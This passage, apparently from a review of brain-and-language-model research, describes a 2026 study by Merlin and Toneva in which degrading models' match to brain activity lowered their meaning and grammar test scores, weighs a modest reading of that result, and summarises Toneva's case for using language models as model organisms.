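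A second kind of controlled comparison changes how well a model matches the brain and tests how this affects its language abilities. In 2026, Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain activity poorly. The models kept their performance on the same text but did worse on a range of language tests, especially those of meaning and grammar. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for strong language ability. A more modest reading is that brain scores and test scores depend on some of the same information, so removing it from a model lowers both. Even this reading would rule out the idea that brain scores reflect only sentence length and timing.

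Toneva (2026) defends this use of models on general grounds in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Although nobody built language models to explain the brain, researchers can change them in ways they can't change a person, then see how this affects the models' match to the brain. Biologists similarly use fruit flies to learn about human genes, even though flies are very different from humans.
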